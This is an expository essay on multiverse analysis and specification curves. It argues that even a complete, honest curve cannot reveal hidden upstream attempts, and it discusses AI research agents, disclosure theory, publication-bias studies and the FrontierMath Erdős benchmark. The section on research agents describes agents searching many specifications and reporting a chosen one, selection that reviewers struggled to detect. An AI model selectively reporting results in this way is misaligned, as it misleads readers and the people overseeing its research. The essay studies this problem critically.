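# What a complete multiverse analysis cannot reveal: hidden questions, datasets, metrics and projects in research by AI agents

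## What does a complete multiverse report show, and what does it take as given?

Multiverse analysis is a statistical method for finding out how far a research result depends on the analyst's choices. Researchers run every analysis they judge reasonable for one question on one dataset and report all of the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size, often with a joint test of whether the whole set shows an effect. Behavioural scientists and statisticians developed both tools in the mid-2010s, when many published findings in psychology were failing to replicate. AI systems can now do this work at scale. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers in 62,409 different ways.

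Both tools address selective reporting, in which researchers try several things, look at the results, and report only some of them. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a typical case, where researchers examine many combinations of treatment, outcome and subpopulation and publish the ones with larger or more significant effects. On that account, the fault is not reporting the other combinations. Statisticians call whole studies that go unreported, whether finished or abandoned, the file drawer.

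P-hacking is selective reporting aimed at a low p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant", and a researcher who tries enough exclusions, measures and comparisons will usually find a result below that threshold. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write the procedure as T(y; φ_best(y)), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about coding, exclusions, controls and comparisons. The researcher runs the test T under many different sets of choices and reports the best result.

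The garden of forking paths is a subtler case, because the researcher may run only one test. The choices still depend on the data, T(y; φ(y)), since different data would have led the same person to a different and equally sensible test. Gelman and Loken imagine a study comparing how Democrats and Republicans do on maths problems about health care and about the military. A pattern only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, and so would a pattern only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. A researcher who notices the pattern among men and tests it can truthfully claim to have made one comparison, but Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, argues that the multiple-comparisons problem remains. One remedy is to fix φ in advance through preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped public record of their question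 and analysis plan before they know the results.

### Twenty-four analyses of one dataset

Preregistration commits a researcher to one path. In a multiverse analysis the researcher takes all the reasonable ones.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an after-school tutoring programme raises maths scores, and it has one school district's records. Three exclusion rules seem reasonable (keep every pupil, drop pupils who changed school during the year, or drop pupils who came to fewer than half the sessions), as do four sets of control variables and two statistical models. Each combination is a specification, a complete set of analysis choices that turns the dataset into a result. The team runs all 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 specifications and sorts the estimated gains from smallest to largest to form the curve. A panel underneath marks the choices behind each estimate. Suppose 22 estimates are positive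 and nine are significant, and all nine come from specifications that leave household income out of the controls. Readers can then see that the finding depends on that one control. An ordinary paper might have reported only one of the nine, and its readers could not have known about this dependence.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; journal version 2020) describes a three-step procedure. The researcher lists the specifications that fit the theory, should be statistically valid and do not duplicate one another, then plots their results, and finally tests them jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Combining the alternatives for five decisions gave 1,728 specifications, of which 37 were significant. To see how often that many would be significant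 by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which destroys any real link between name and deaths, and ran every specification on each shuffled version. At least 37 were significant in 425 of the 500 versions, for a joint p-value of 0.85. This calculation assumes that the choice of specifications did not depend on the outcomes. The result of a field experiment on job applications held up far better. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85.

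The word "multiverse" comes from a 2016 article by Sara Steegen and colleagues, who re-analysed a study of fertility and women's religious and political attitudes. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, that re-analysis mainly varied how the data were processed and included between 120 and 210 specifications. Later multiverses often vary the statistical model as well, and some have billions of specifications.

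### What the originators promised

Simonsohn and colleagues called their method a "(partial) solution" to selective reporting. Their diagram shows the few specifications a paper normally contains as a small grey dot inside a red circle, which holds all the specifications the researcher considers reasonable. The method expands the report only from the dot to the circle. They argued that a researcher will find it harder to report a whole family of analyses selectively, without detection, than a single one. They also conceded that experts will draw different circles, that no algorithm can settle who is right, and that nobody thinks of every valid analysis in one sitting.

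Steegen and colleagues were about as modest in their claims for the multiverse. They offered it as a way to avoid or at least reduce selective reporting by showing how fragile a result is, and they denied that it was a formal test for selective reporting or any other questionable practice. Both promises concern what researchers do with a dataset and a question they already have.

A multiverse analysis takes its question and dataset as given, and how much that matters depends on who runs it and why. Rohrer and colleagues separate three uses: critique, persuasion and inference. A critic takes someone else's published study and asks what other analyses could have found. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) notes that most multiverse analyses are done after publication in this way, and describes their purpose as finding the conditions under which a result stays stable, weakens or changes direction.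 Taking the question and dataset as given does no harm here, because the critic inherits both. In persuasion, researchers run a multiverse on their own finding to head off objections, but they also chose the question and the data and decided whether to publish. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may omit multiverses that give their conclusions too little support.

They also call the multiverse "not forensic", meaning that it requires no record of the analyses that anyone actually ran. This helps critics, because the original authors rarely kept such a record, but it is the main limitation when an author uses a multiverse to persuade readers.

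### The order of research decisions

Researchers choose a specification late in a study. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019), a study of decisions and selective reporting in data analysis, refers to a checklist that covers study design, data collection, analysis and reporting, in that order. A simplified order for the tutoring team follows.

| Decision | The tutoring team's choice | What a complete multiverse report contains |
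|---|---|---|
| Project | Tutoring, rather than class size or school meals | The one project |
| Question | Does tutoring help with maths, rather than reading? | The one question |
| Dataset | This district's records, rather than a neighbour's | Usually the one dataset |
| Metric | The state test, rather than course grades | One metric, unless the team varies it |
| Definition of the multiverse | Three exclusion rules, four control sets, two models | The final version, without earlier drafts |
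| Specification | All 24 combinations | All 24 results |
| Report | Publish, and decide what to stress | The published report, without any that the team shelved |

Choosing among the 24 specifications by their results would be analysis-stage selection, which the curve reveals. Upstream selection means choosing among projects, questions, datasets, metrics or candidate multiverses by their results. A team that studies tutoring out of interest has not selected by results. But if the team looked at reading scores first, found no effect and moved on to maths, the reading analysis is a hidden attempt, meaning a try that appears in neither the report nor the curve. The number of attempts is the count of all comparable tries, including those the team dropped.

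Defining the multiverse is an awkward stage because it looks like part of the analysis. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes an iterative workflow in which analysts run a multiverse, revise it to match what now seems reasonable, and run it again. This involves peeking, which means seeing outcome data, or results computed from them, before fixing the set of specifications. An analyst can peek in good faith, for instance while looking for coding errors, and the published set may still include every specification that its definition allows.

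How a multiverse is defined can determine its conclusion, even when nobody alleges that the analysts peeked at the results first. Rohrer and colleagues describe how Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets about teenagers and digital technology and concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of the decisions, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being.

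### A boundary that researchers can move

Whether selection is upstream or analysis-stage depends on what the researchers put into the multiverse. If the tutoring team adds course grades as a second metric, the multiverse doubles to 48 specifications and the reader sees the results for both metrics. The choice of metric is upstream if the team instead tries course grades, dislikes the results and leaves them out. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, accept that a multiverse may include the choice of measure when a study could measure something in several ways. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* goes further, covering multiverses that span several outcomes, treatments and subpopulations.

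In the finance project, Gao and Xiao fixed one main claim per paper before any agent estimated an alternative specification. The grid could then vary how the outcome was defined, but not which outcome was studied. Among papers where any choice made a difference, the definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in 21%, more often than any other. The papers in the sample reuse just 13 natural experiments (events, such as a change in trading rules, that affect some firms but not others). Gao and Xiao point out that researchers who test many outcomes of the same event face a multiple-testing problem, which no single paper's grid could capture.

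The 1,728 specifications in the hurricane study included six ways of handling extreme storms, but none added storms that the original study had not covered. In their supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues list some that could have been added: hurricanes elsewhere in the world, a few Atlantic hurricanes missing from the official list, and named tropical storms, which would have more than doubled the sample. They judged it sensible to test these too, but left them out of the demonstration because most papers cannot extend their data so easily. Because they disclosed this choice, a reader can check it, but a researcher who had tried the tropical storms and dropped them without saying so could have published the same curve.

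A team can't solve this by including everything, because a multiverse that covers too much can no longer be interpreted. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better justified in every decision, the fully justified analysis is only about 3% of the set. They also endorse an earlier remark by Simonsohn and colleagues that analyses with and without certain covariates answer different questions, which casts some doubt on the tutoring team's four control sets. Rohrer and colleagues make the same point about estimands, the exact quantities that analyses are meant to estimate. If the estimands differ, nobody can tell what the spread of results means, so the curve can be interpreted only if the question is fixed. A careful team with five questions would have to publish five multiverses, and a reader who saw only one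 would learn nothing from it about the other four.

### Why research agents raise the stakes

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as choosing experiments, writing code, analysing data and drafting the report. The operator is the person or organisation that runs research agents and decides which of their outputs to publish. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observe in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that agents, like human analysts, decide which variables to use, which observations to include, which models to fit and which results to emphasise. In their experiments, one agent searched through 100 candidate specifications in about 15 minutes, at a cost of about $1.68. Reviewers who saw only a summary of the analysis each agent chose to report had trouble spotting the selection. A complete multiverse is a good way to address the selection found in that experiment,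 which held the question and dataset fixed.

The earlier decisions have also become cheap to repeat. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that an agent-run multiverse assessment of a published paper costs $28 to $96, with a median of $56, and takes the agents 2.0 to 4.9 hours. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that completed whole studies with human participants, each within hours and for about $114, excluding recruitment costs. At these prices, $1,000 pays for 17 multiverses or eight complete studies. An operator could run an honest multiverse on each of 17 questions and publish the one that looks best. Human teams could always do this in principle, but Gao and Xiao cite replication teams that needed 13 active days on average to reproduce one article and check its robustness, and few people can repeat that work 17 times for one publication.

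Agents' research still has obvious weaknesses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do all the research engineering on two AI papers, but both manuscripts broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. An operator who selects among many runs has to polish only the one worth publishing, so these flaws are less of an obstacle than they seem. Agents can record the sequence of their actions, code, outputs and decisions in a trace log, but an operator can keep it private.

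An agent could fabricate results or omit inconvenient specifications, but from here on we assume that the disclosed multiverse is complete and truthful: it contains every specification the researchers judged reasonable for their question and dataset, they ran each one, and they published the real numbers. This assumption is generous, given that Simonsohn and colleagues doubted whether anyone could list every valid analysis. Under it, readers can see any selection among specifications, so any selection that stays hidden must have happened upstream of the multiverse.

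## Why can a complete and honest specification curve still mislead?

Suppose an operator runs 20 projects on 20 unrelated questions, and none of the effects it is looking for exists. Every project ends in a complete multiverse with a valid joint test that has a 5% false positive rate. The operator publishes a project that passes the test and shelves the others. Nothing in the published report is false, but the operator had a better than even chance of getting at least one false positive to publish.

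One project without a real effect fails the test with probability 0.95. K independent projects of this kind all fail with probability 0.95^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^K. That is 23% for five projects and 64% for 20, and it first exceeds 50% at 14. At the median price, $1,000 buys 17 multiverses, which would give an operator a 58% chance. Projects that share data tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers these figures somewhat.

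The joint test worked correctly in every project, but its 5% error rate doesn't apply to the project the reader sees, because the operator picked that project after seeing the results.

### Why the whole curve moves

A complete multiverse can expose a fluke that comes from an analysis choice, because the fluke will appear in one or two specifications and not in the rest. But the tutoring team's 24 specifications all use largely the same pupils and test scores. If the tutored pupils happened to have a good year for unrelated reasons, nearly every specification will show a gain.

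A small model puts numbers on this. When there is no true effect, let the estimate in project j under specification s be

u_j + e_js

in standard-error units. The term u_j is chance error that every specification in the project shares, with variance 0.8. The term e_js is error specific to one specification, with variance 0.2. The two variances add up to 1, so each specification on its own is an ordinary test. It passes a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for positive effects, if the estimate exceeds 1.645.

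Among 20 such projects, the largest shared error is 1.67 on average. This is the mean of the largest of 20 standard normal draws, 1.87, multiplied by the shared error's standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.894. The specifications in that luckiest project scatter around 1.67 with a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.447. Zero is 3.7 standard deviations below the centre of the curve, so nearly every estimate is positive. The significance threshold of 1.645 is just below the centre, so about 52% of the specifications pass. In a multiverse of 24, the reader would typically see 24 positive estimates, 12 or 13 of them significant, compared with 22 positive estimates in the tutoring team's curve.

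| Null projects tried | Chance that at least one passes a 5% joint test | Expected shared error of the luckiest | Positive specifications at that value | Specifications passing at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.04 | 99% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.67 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.24 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The operator cannot observe the shared error u_j directly, but the average of a project's 24 estimates usually lies within about 0.1 of it, so choosing the project with the best average is almost the same as choosing the one with the most favorable u_j. Extra specifications barely help the reader, because only new data can reduce the shared part of the variance. The average of S specifications has variance 0.8 + 0.2/S, which falls from 0.808 with 24 specifications to 0.800 with 2,400.

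The 80/20 split is an assumption, and the numbers depend on it. If the shared and specific variances were equal, 97% of the specifications in the luckiest of 20 projects would be positive and 32% would pass. Real datasets can behave much like the 80/20 version, though. Simonsohn and colleagues warn that specifications run on one dataset are not independent, and that most will have the same sign even when there is no effect. In the job-application experiment, all 90 estimates had the same sign, but the p-value for that was only 0.125. Since they count ties at half weight, about a quarter of their shuffled datasets must also have produced 90 estimates with the same sign. The 80/20 model predicts 23% for a multiverse of that size. For the hurricanes, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates had the predicted sign, with a p-value of 0.156.

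Agreement among specifications is therefore weak protection against chance in the data. The joint test handles this much better than visual inspection does, because every shuffled dataset has the same overlap between specifications as the real one. But the shuffling accounts only for chance within one project. In the model, a curve of 24 specifications centred on 1.67 has a joint p-value of about 0.03. To allow for the operator's choice, an analyst would have to shuffle all 20 datasets, keep the best curve from each round, and compare the published curve with those best curves, which would give a p-value of about 0.47. Nobody can run that test from the published report, because it needs the 19 datasets that the operator left out.

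### One attempt and twenty attempts can leave the same report

Perhaps a cleverer statistic could detect the selection from the published curve alone. It can't, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Any report r, with all its data, code, specifications and results, could have come from either of two histories. In the first, a team carried out a single project and obtained r. In the second, an operator carried out 20 projects, obtained r from one of them and worse results from the rest, and published only r. The report is identical in both cases, so any statistic T(r) computed from it has the same value, and no rule based on T can distinguish one attempt from twenty.

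A very good curve would still suggest hidden attempts to a reader who knew that no effect existed. In the model, a shared error of 1.67 is about 11 times as likely to come from the best of 20 null projects as from a single null project. But a real effect of modest size could easily produce the same curve on the first try. Readers don't know whether the effect is real, so they can't treat an impressive curve as a sign of hidden attempts without also penalising discoveries.

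The reader can then rely only on a prior, a judgement from outside the report about how many attempts were likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the operator made one attempt and a 10% chance that it made 20. If no effects exist, the chance of a publishable success is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 64%, or about 11%, so even this mild suspicion more than doubles the advertised rate of 5%. The reader might base the prior on the operator's reputation or on the cost of a project, but agents make projects so cheap that cost is only a weak reason to assume a single attempt.

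A reasonable objection to this counting is that if the 20 questions are unrelated, a failed project on school meals shouldn't change anyone's mind about tutoring. On a Bayesian view, that is right. A reader who starts with the right probability that tutoring works, and updates it correctly on the tutoring data, can ignore failures elsewhere.

The right starting probability depends on how the operator found the question. A team that can run only one project will probably choose a promising one, perhaps with an even chance of a real effect. An operator that can hide its failures loses little by trying long shots, and perhaps only one in 20 of its questions has a real effect. If the joint test detects real effects 80% of the time, a pass means a 94% chance of a real effect for the team and a 46% chance for the operator, even though their reports could be identical. The objection also fails when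 the hidden attempts concern the same claim. If the operator tried tutoring in four other districts and found nothing, those results, which the reader never sees, are direct evidence that tutoring does not work in general.

### What readers can infer from silence

Readers can also draw conclusions from what an operator leaves out. Economists have studied when this works, usually for sellers or company managers rather than researchers.

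Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, much as the operator here cannot falsify a multiverse. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. In a simple case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each seller knows the quality of their own product. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of average quality, 50, sellers above 50 gain by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 25, so sellers above 25 disclose too. This continues until buyers assume the worst about anyone who says nothing. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published his own account the same year, with essentially the same argument.

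If research worked like this, hidden attempts would do little damage. Readers would treat a missing result on reading scores as a bad one, and the tutoring team would gain nothing by hiding it. But Milgrom notes that his proof relies on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing it by making N a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but left that case for others. An operator's number of attempts is such a number, since readers cannot verify it.

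A second version of Milgrom's model shows why N matters. The buyer can take in only k of the N observations, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that the unreported observations are no better than the worst of the reported ones. A reader who knew that a curve was the best of 20 could discount it in the same way. Milgrom makes a similar point about auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders lower their bids to allow for this, and knowing how many rivals they have helps them do this. Readers of a published project likewise see a winner that the operator picked privately, but they don't know how many projects it was picked from.

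Later work dropped the assumption that investors know whether a manager has information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's earnings. One of his explanations is that a manager may have no information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this case. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news, so managers disclose good news and withhold bad news.

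The simple example shows how much protection this gives. Let quality run evenly from 0 to 100 again, but now suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager has no information. Managers disclose any value above a threshold t, and t has to equal what investors believe about a silent manager:

t = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (t/100)]

The top line combines uninformed managers, whose average is 50, with informed managers below the threshold, whose average is t/2. Solving for t gives about 41. Investors therefore value every silent manager at 41, although those who are hiding something average only 21. This undervalues honest managers with nothing to disclose, whose average is 50. If the chance of having no information falls to 10%, the threshold drops to 24, and at 0% it drops to zero, which is Milgrom's result.

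It is even harder to interpret what a research report leaves out. A reader who sees no result for reading scores can at least wonder whether the team looked at them, but has no reason to think of a shelved project on school meals and cannot list the other questions an operator might have tried.

One theoretical result is somewhat reassuring. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, models a biased researcher who chooses how much research to do and which results to report. When readers cannot observe the amount of research, the researcher does more of it and, in equilibrium, discloses everything. This extra research is "the cost of proving your honesty" in the paper's subtitle, but it can benefit society, so a rule forcing disclosure may make things worse.

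That equilibrium requires readers to understand the researcher's incentives and respond to them correctly. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on a related model, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Participants acting as researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and those acting as evaluators decided whether to approve the result. The paper reports that the researchers behaved as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, while the evaluators departed significantly from the theory. The experiment concerned the choice of sample within a study, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden projects. But it suggests that real readers discount results less reliably than the readers in the models.

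### A correction that needs the missing number

Finance has a formula for discounting the best result from many trials. Analysts often judge an investment strategy with a backtest, which simulates how it would have performed on past prices. They summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the volatility of that excess return. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, point out that analysts can now backtest millions or even billions of strategies. Someone who sees only the best result and does not account for the number of trials will expect too much from that strategy.

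Their correction starts from the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

E[max SR] ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio with this hurdle instead of with zero, and also corrects for non-normal returns.

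For N = 20, the square bracket is 1.90, close to the exact value of 1.87 in the earlier model. The hurdle for the shared error of the best of 20 null projects is therefore 1.90 × 0.894, or 1.70. The published curve is centred at 1.67, which is below the hurdle, so no evidence of an effect remains. If the operator had made only one attempt, the hurdle would be zero and the same curve would count as fairly good evidence.

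A specification curve does not include N, the number of trials, or σ, the spread of results across them. Estimating σ requires the results of all the trials, including the unsuccessful ones. The formula treats the trials as independent, so 20 slight variations on one strategy should count as fewer than 20. An analyst who kept records of every backtest can make these adjustments, but an outside reader can only guess at them.

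The guess can be rough because the hurdle rises slowly with the number of trials. The bracket is about 2.5 for 100 trials, 3.3 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A reader who can estimate an upper limit on the number of trials can therefore rule out luck for some results without knowing the true count.

### When hidden attempts do little harm

The easiest case is a large effect, meaning one many standard errors from zero. Chance produces an estimate at least six standard errors above zero about once in a billion tries. Even if an operator had hidden a million attempts, the probability that any of them reached that level by chance would be only about one in a thousand.

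In the job-application experiment, the main result could survive 19 hidden attempts, but a second finding could not. Simonsohn and colleagues obtained a joint p-value below 0.002 for the main result, the gap in callbacks. If that were the best of 20 projects, the corrected p-value would still be below 0.04. The experimenters also concluded that applicants with distinctively Black names gain less from a better CV. For that claim, 79 of the 90 estimates had the predicted sign, 13 were significant, and the median estimate had a p-value of 0.030. If that were the best of 20 projects, the corrected p-value would be 0.46. These hidden attempts are hypothetical, but a reader who knew nothing about the experimenters could trust the main result much more than the claim about CVs.

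An effect many standard errors from zero rules out luck but not bias. An operator that searches many datasets may find one with a recording error or a badly chosen comparison group that could make the estimate enormous in every specification.

Independent confirmation, in which another team runs the published multiverse unchanged on fresh data, works for smaller effects. The operator's choice of project did not depend on the fresh data, so the test has its ordinary 5% error rate however many projects the operator dropped. The chance that 20 null projects yield a publishable success that then passes the second test is 64% × 5%, or about 3%. The luckiest project's shared error of 1.67 does not carry over to the new data, where the expected estimate is zero. This works only if the second result is published whichever way it turns out. An operator that ran its own confirmations and published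 only the favourable ones would again be hiding attempts.

A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem no matter how many attempts failed first, and it needs no large effect or second dataset. But a claim about how often a system finds proofs depends on the failures. A p-value is more like that claim than like a proof, because it also describes how often a procedure would give a certain result.

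*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports both kinds of claim side by side. The research organisation Epoch AI published the benchmark in September 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves the exact statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

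Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark partly because AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems without disclosing which other problems they had tried. They call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The choice of problems can also mislead. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions only slightly modified known techniques, so an operator could solve an impressive number by picking easy ones. Bloom therefore chose the benchmark's 68 problems in advance for interest and difficulty.

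In the official run, each of five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but spent $405 on it. It could exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the software metered its spending at an older model's lower rates. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result in the score because they had fixed the budget beforehand.

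They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Counting every attempt, it resolved five of the 68.

| | Official run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Budget | $300 per conjecture | Varied, often larger |
| Total computing cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per resolved conjecture | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

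All five solutions passed the checker. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether they are correct, but it matters a great deal for what they show about Astra. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. It also failed a total of 172 times on 56 of the conjectures that it never resolved. An announcement that presented only the five proofs would have been true, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that Astra solves such problems reliably and cheaply. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says several times that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score.

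The number of solved conjectures had since grown to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The page lists official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outside solutions separately, because 17 out of 68 is not the success rate of any one system.

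## What happens when whole questions and projects are dropped?

Leaving studies unpublished can distort a literature even when every study is sound. Suppose 100 teams each run one well-designed experiment on an effect that does not exist. About five will get a significant result by chance. If all five publish, but only one in ten of the other 95 teams does, the literature will contain five positive results and nine or ten null ones. About a third of the published results will be false positives, although no team ran more than one project.

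Teams also abandon projects because the money runs out or the data never arrive. A model from Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, shows why the reason matters. Let x be a study's estimate, θ the true effect and p(x) the probability that a study with estimate x reaches print. Published estimates then follow

f(x | θ) × p(x) / E[p(X) | θ]

where f is the distribution that estimates would have without selection, and the bottom term is the average publication probability for studies of that effect. If teams drop projects only for cost, p(x) is the same for every x and cancels out. Readers learn less about expensive topics, but the results they do see have the advertised error rates. If teams drop projects because of their results, p(x) changes with x and the published estimates are biased, however carefully each team worked.

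In practice, the two reasons are hard to tell apart. A team that sees weak early results may spend its remaining budget elsewhere and sincerely call this a cost decision. The test is whether it would have stopped at the same point if the early results had looked strong. A list of abandoned projects helps answer this only if it also records when the team first saw the outcomes.

### When someone kept the full list

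Outsiders usually don't know which projects researchers left unpublished. Two well-known studies got around this by starting from a list that someone other than the researchers had kept.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS, which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers have rejected more than three-quarters of proposals since 2010, and every study needs adequate statistical power, so the unpublished experiments were not just the weak ones.

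The archive listed 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched online for papers from each. They found nothing for more than 100 studies, so they emailed the researchers to ask what had happened and what the results were. They excluded seven book chapters and 21 studies whose results or fate they could not establish, which left 221.

| Authors' description of the result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
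|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Most of the selection happened before any editor saw a paper. Among studies that researchers wrote up, 59% of those with null results and 64% of those with strong results were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication. The comparison is imprecise because only 17 of these studies had null results.

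Authors may still have been responding to what they expected from journals. Of 26 who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication. Nine had given the paper a lower priority and turned to other work, which is the less clear-cut kind of cost decision described above. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypothesis, using smaller convenience samples. Even a complete multiverse analysis of one of those samples would not have told readers about the null result from the larger, representative experiment.

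For drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a comparable list. Companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, specify their methods in advance and report the results to the agency. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They got the reviews of the four newer drugs from the agency's website and those of the eight older drugs from paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Before counting a trial as unpublished, they searched for a matching journal article and contacted the manufacturer.

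The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 across all the trials. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

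The articles on the 11 trials that appeared as positive highlighted a favourable result instead of the outcome the company had registered. A complete multiverse might have exposed this if it included the registered outcome. It could not have helped with the 22 missing trials, because there was no article in which to report one.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies or journals were responsible for the missing trials. Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that for newer antidepressants, all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones were published in a form that agreed with the FDA.

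### Thousands of questions for one dataset

A TESS researcher had one experiment to publish or drop, whereas software can search thousands of questions in existing data, and a language model can then write up the successes.

For example, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, combined items from company accounts into 31,460 signals that might predict which shares earn higher returns. Removing duplicates and signals with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 predicted returns at the 5% significance level when shares were sorted into ten equally weighted groups. Only 640 also did so under three stricter ways of forming the groups, and 183 of those still predicted returns after an adjustment for six known risk factors. A final comparison with closely related predictors left 96.

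One language model named each surviving signal, so that current assets divided by a measure of earnings became "Operating Liquidity Margin". Another model wrote three complete papers about each signal, each with a different theory of why the signal should work. The search took about a day of computing, and writing the 288 papers took minutes. Novy-Marx and Velikov call this industrialised HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"). The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), has 95 signals instead of 96.

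A complete multiverse for the paper on Operating Liquidity Margin would vary the number of groups, the weighting and the risk adjustment. Most of the results would look strong, because the search kept only signals that had already passed tests of this kind. Their robustness should therefore reassure readers less than it normally would. Readers would need to know about the other 17,073 signals to judge how impressive the results are.

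The surviving signals are probably not all flukes. If all 17,074 signals were worthless, about 850 would pass the first test by chance, and more than eight times as many passed. This comparison is rough because related signals tend to pass together. Novy-Marx and Velikov also cite evidence that predictors found by data mining do about as well in later data as predictors from peer-reviewed papers. Both kinds keep only about half their predictive power, so human researchers may have been selecting on a similar scale.

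In health research, the selection is harder to see because no one has published the full search. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Its latest release has over 700 variables, which free software can load directly into an analysis program. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that used the survey to link one predictor to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, contributed to the rise, but they inferred this from the pattern and did not measure AI use in the papers.

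Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association. None corrected for multiple tests. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, even when the tests are related. For m tests, it adjusts a p-value to roughly

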